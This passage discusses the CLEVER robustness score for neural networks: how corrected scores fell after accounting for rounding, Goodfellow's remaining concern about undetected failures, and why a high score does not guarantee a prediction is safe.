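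The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so the rounding did not inflate the corrected scores. This answers the counterexample for a designer who knows where the rounding is. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that situation, and his concern about undetected failures remains. The corrected score is also still an estimate rather than a bound, since CLEVER's scores had been too high for up to a quarter of the Inception-v3 images even without deliberate masking. CLEVER can help a designer compare networks and identify attacks that could be stronger, but a high score does not guarantee that a particular prediction is safe.
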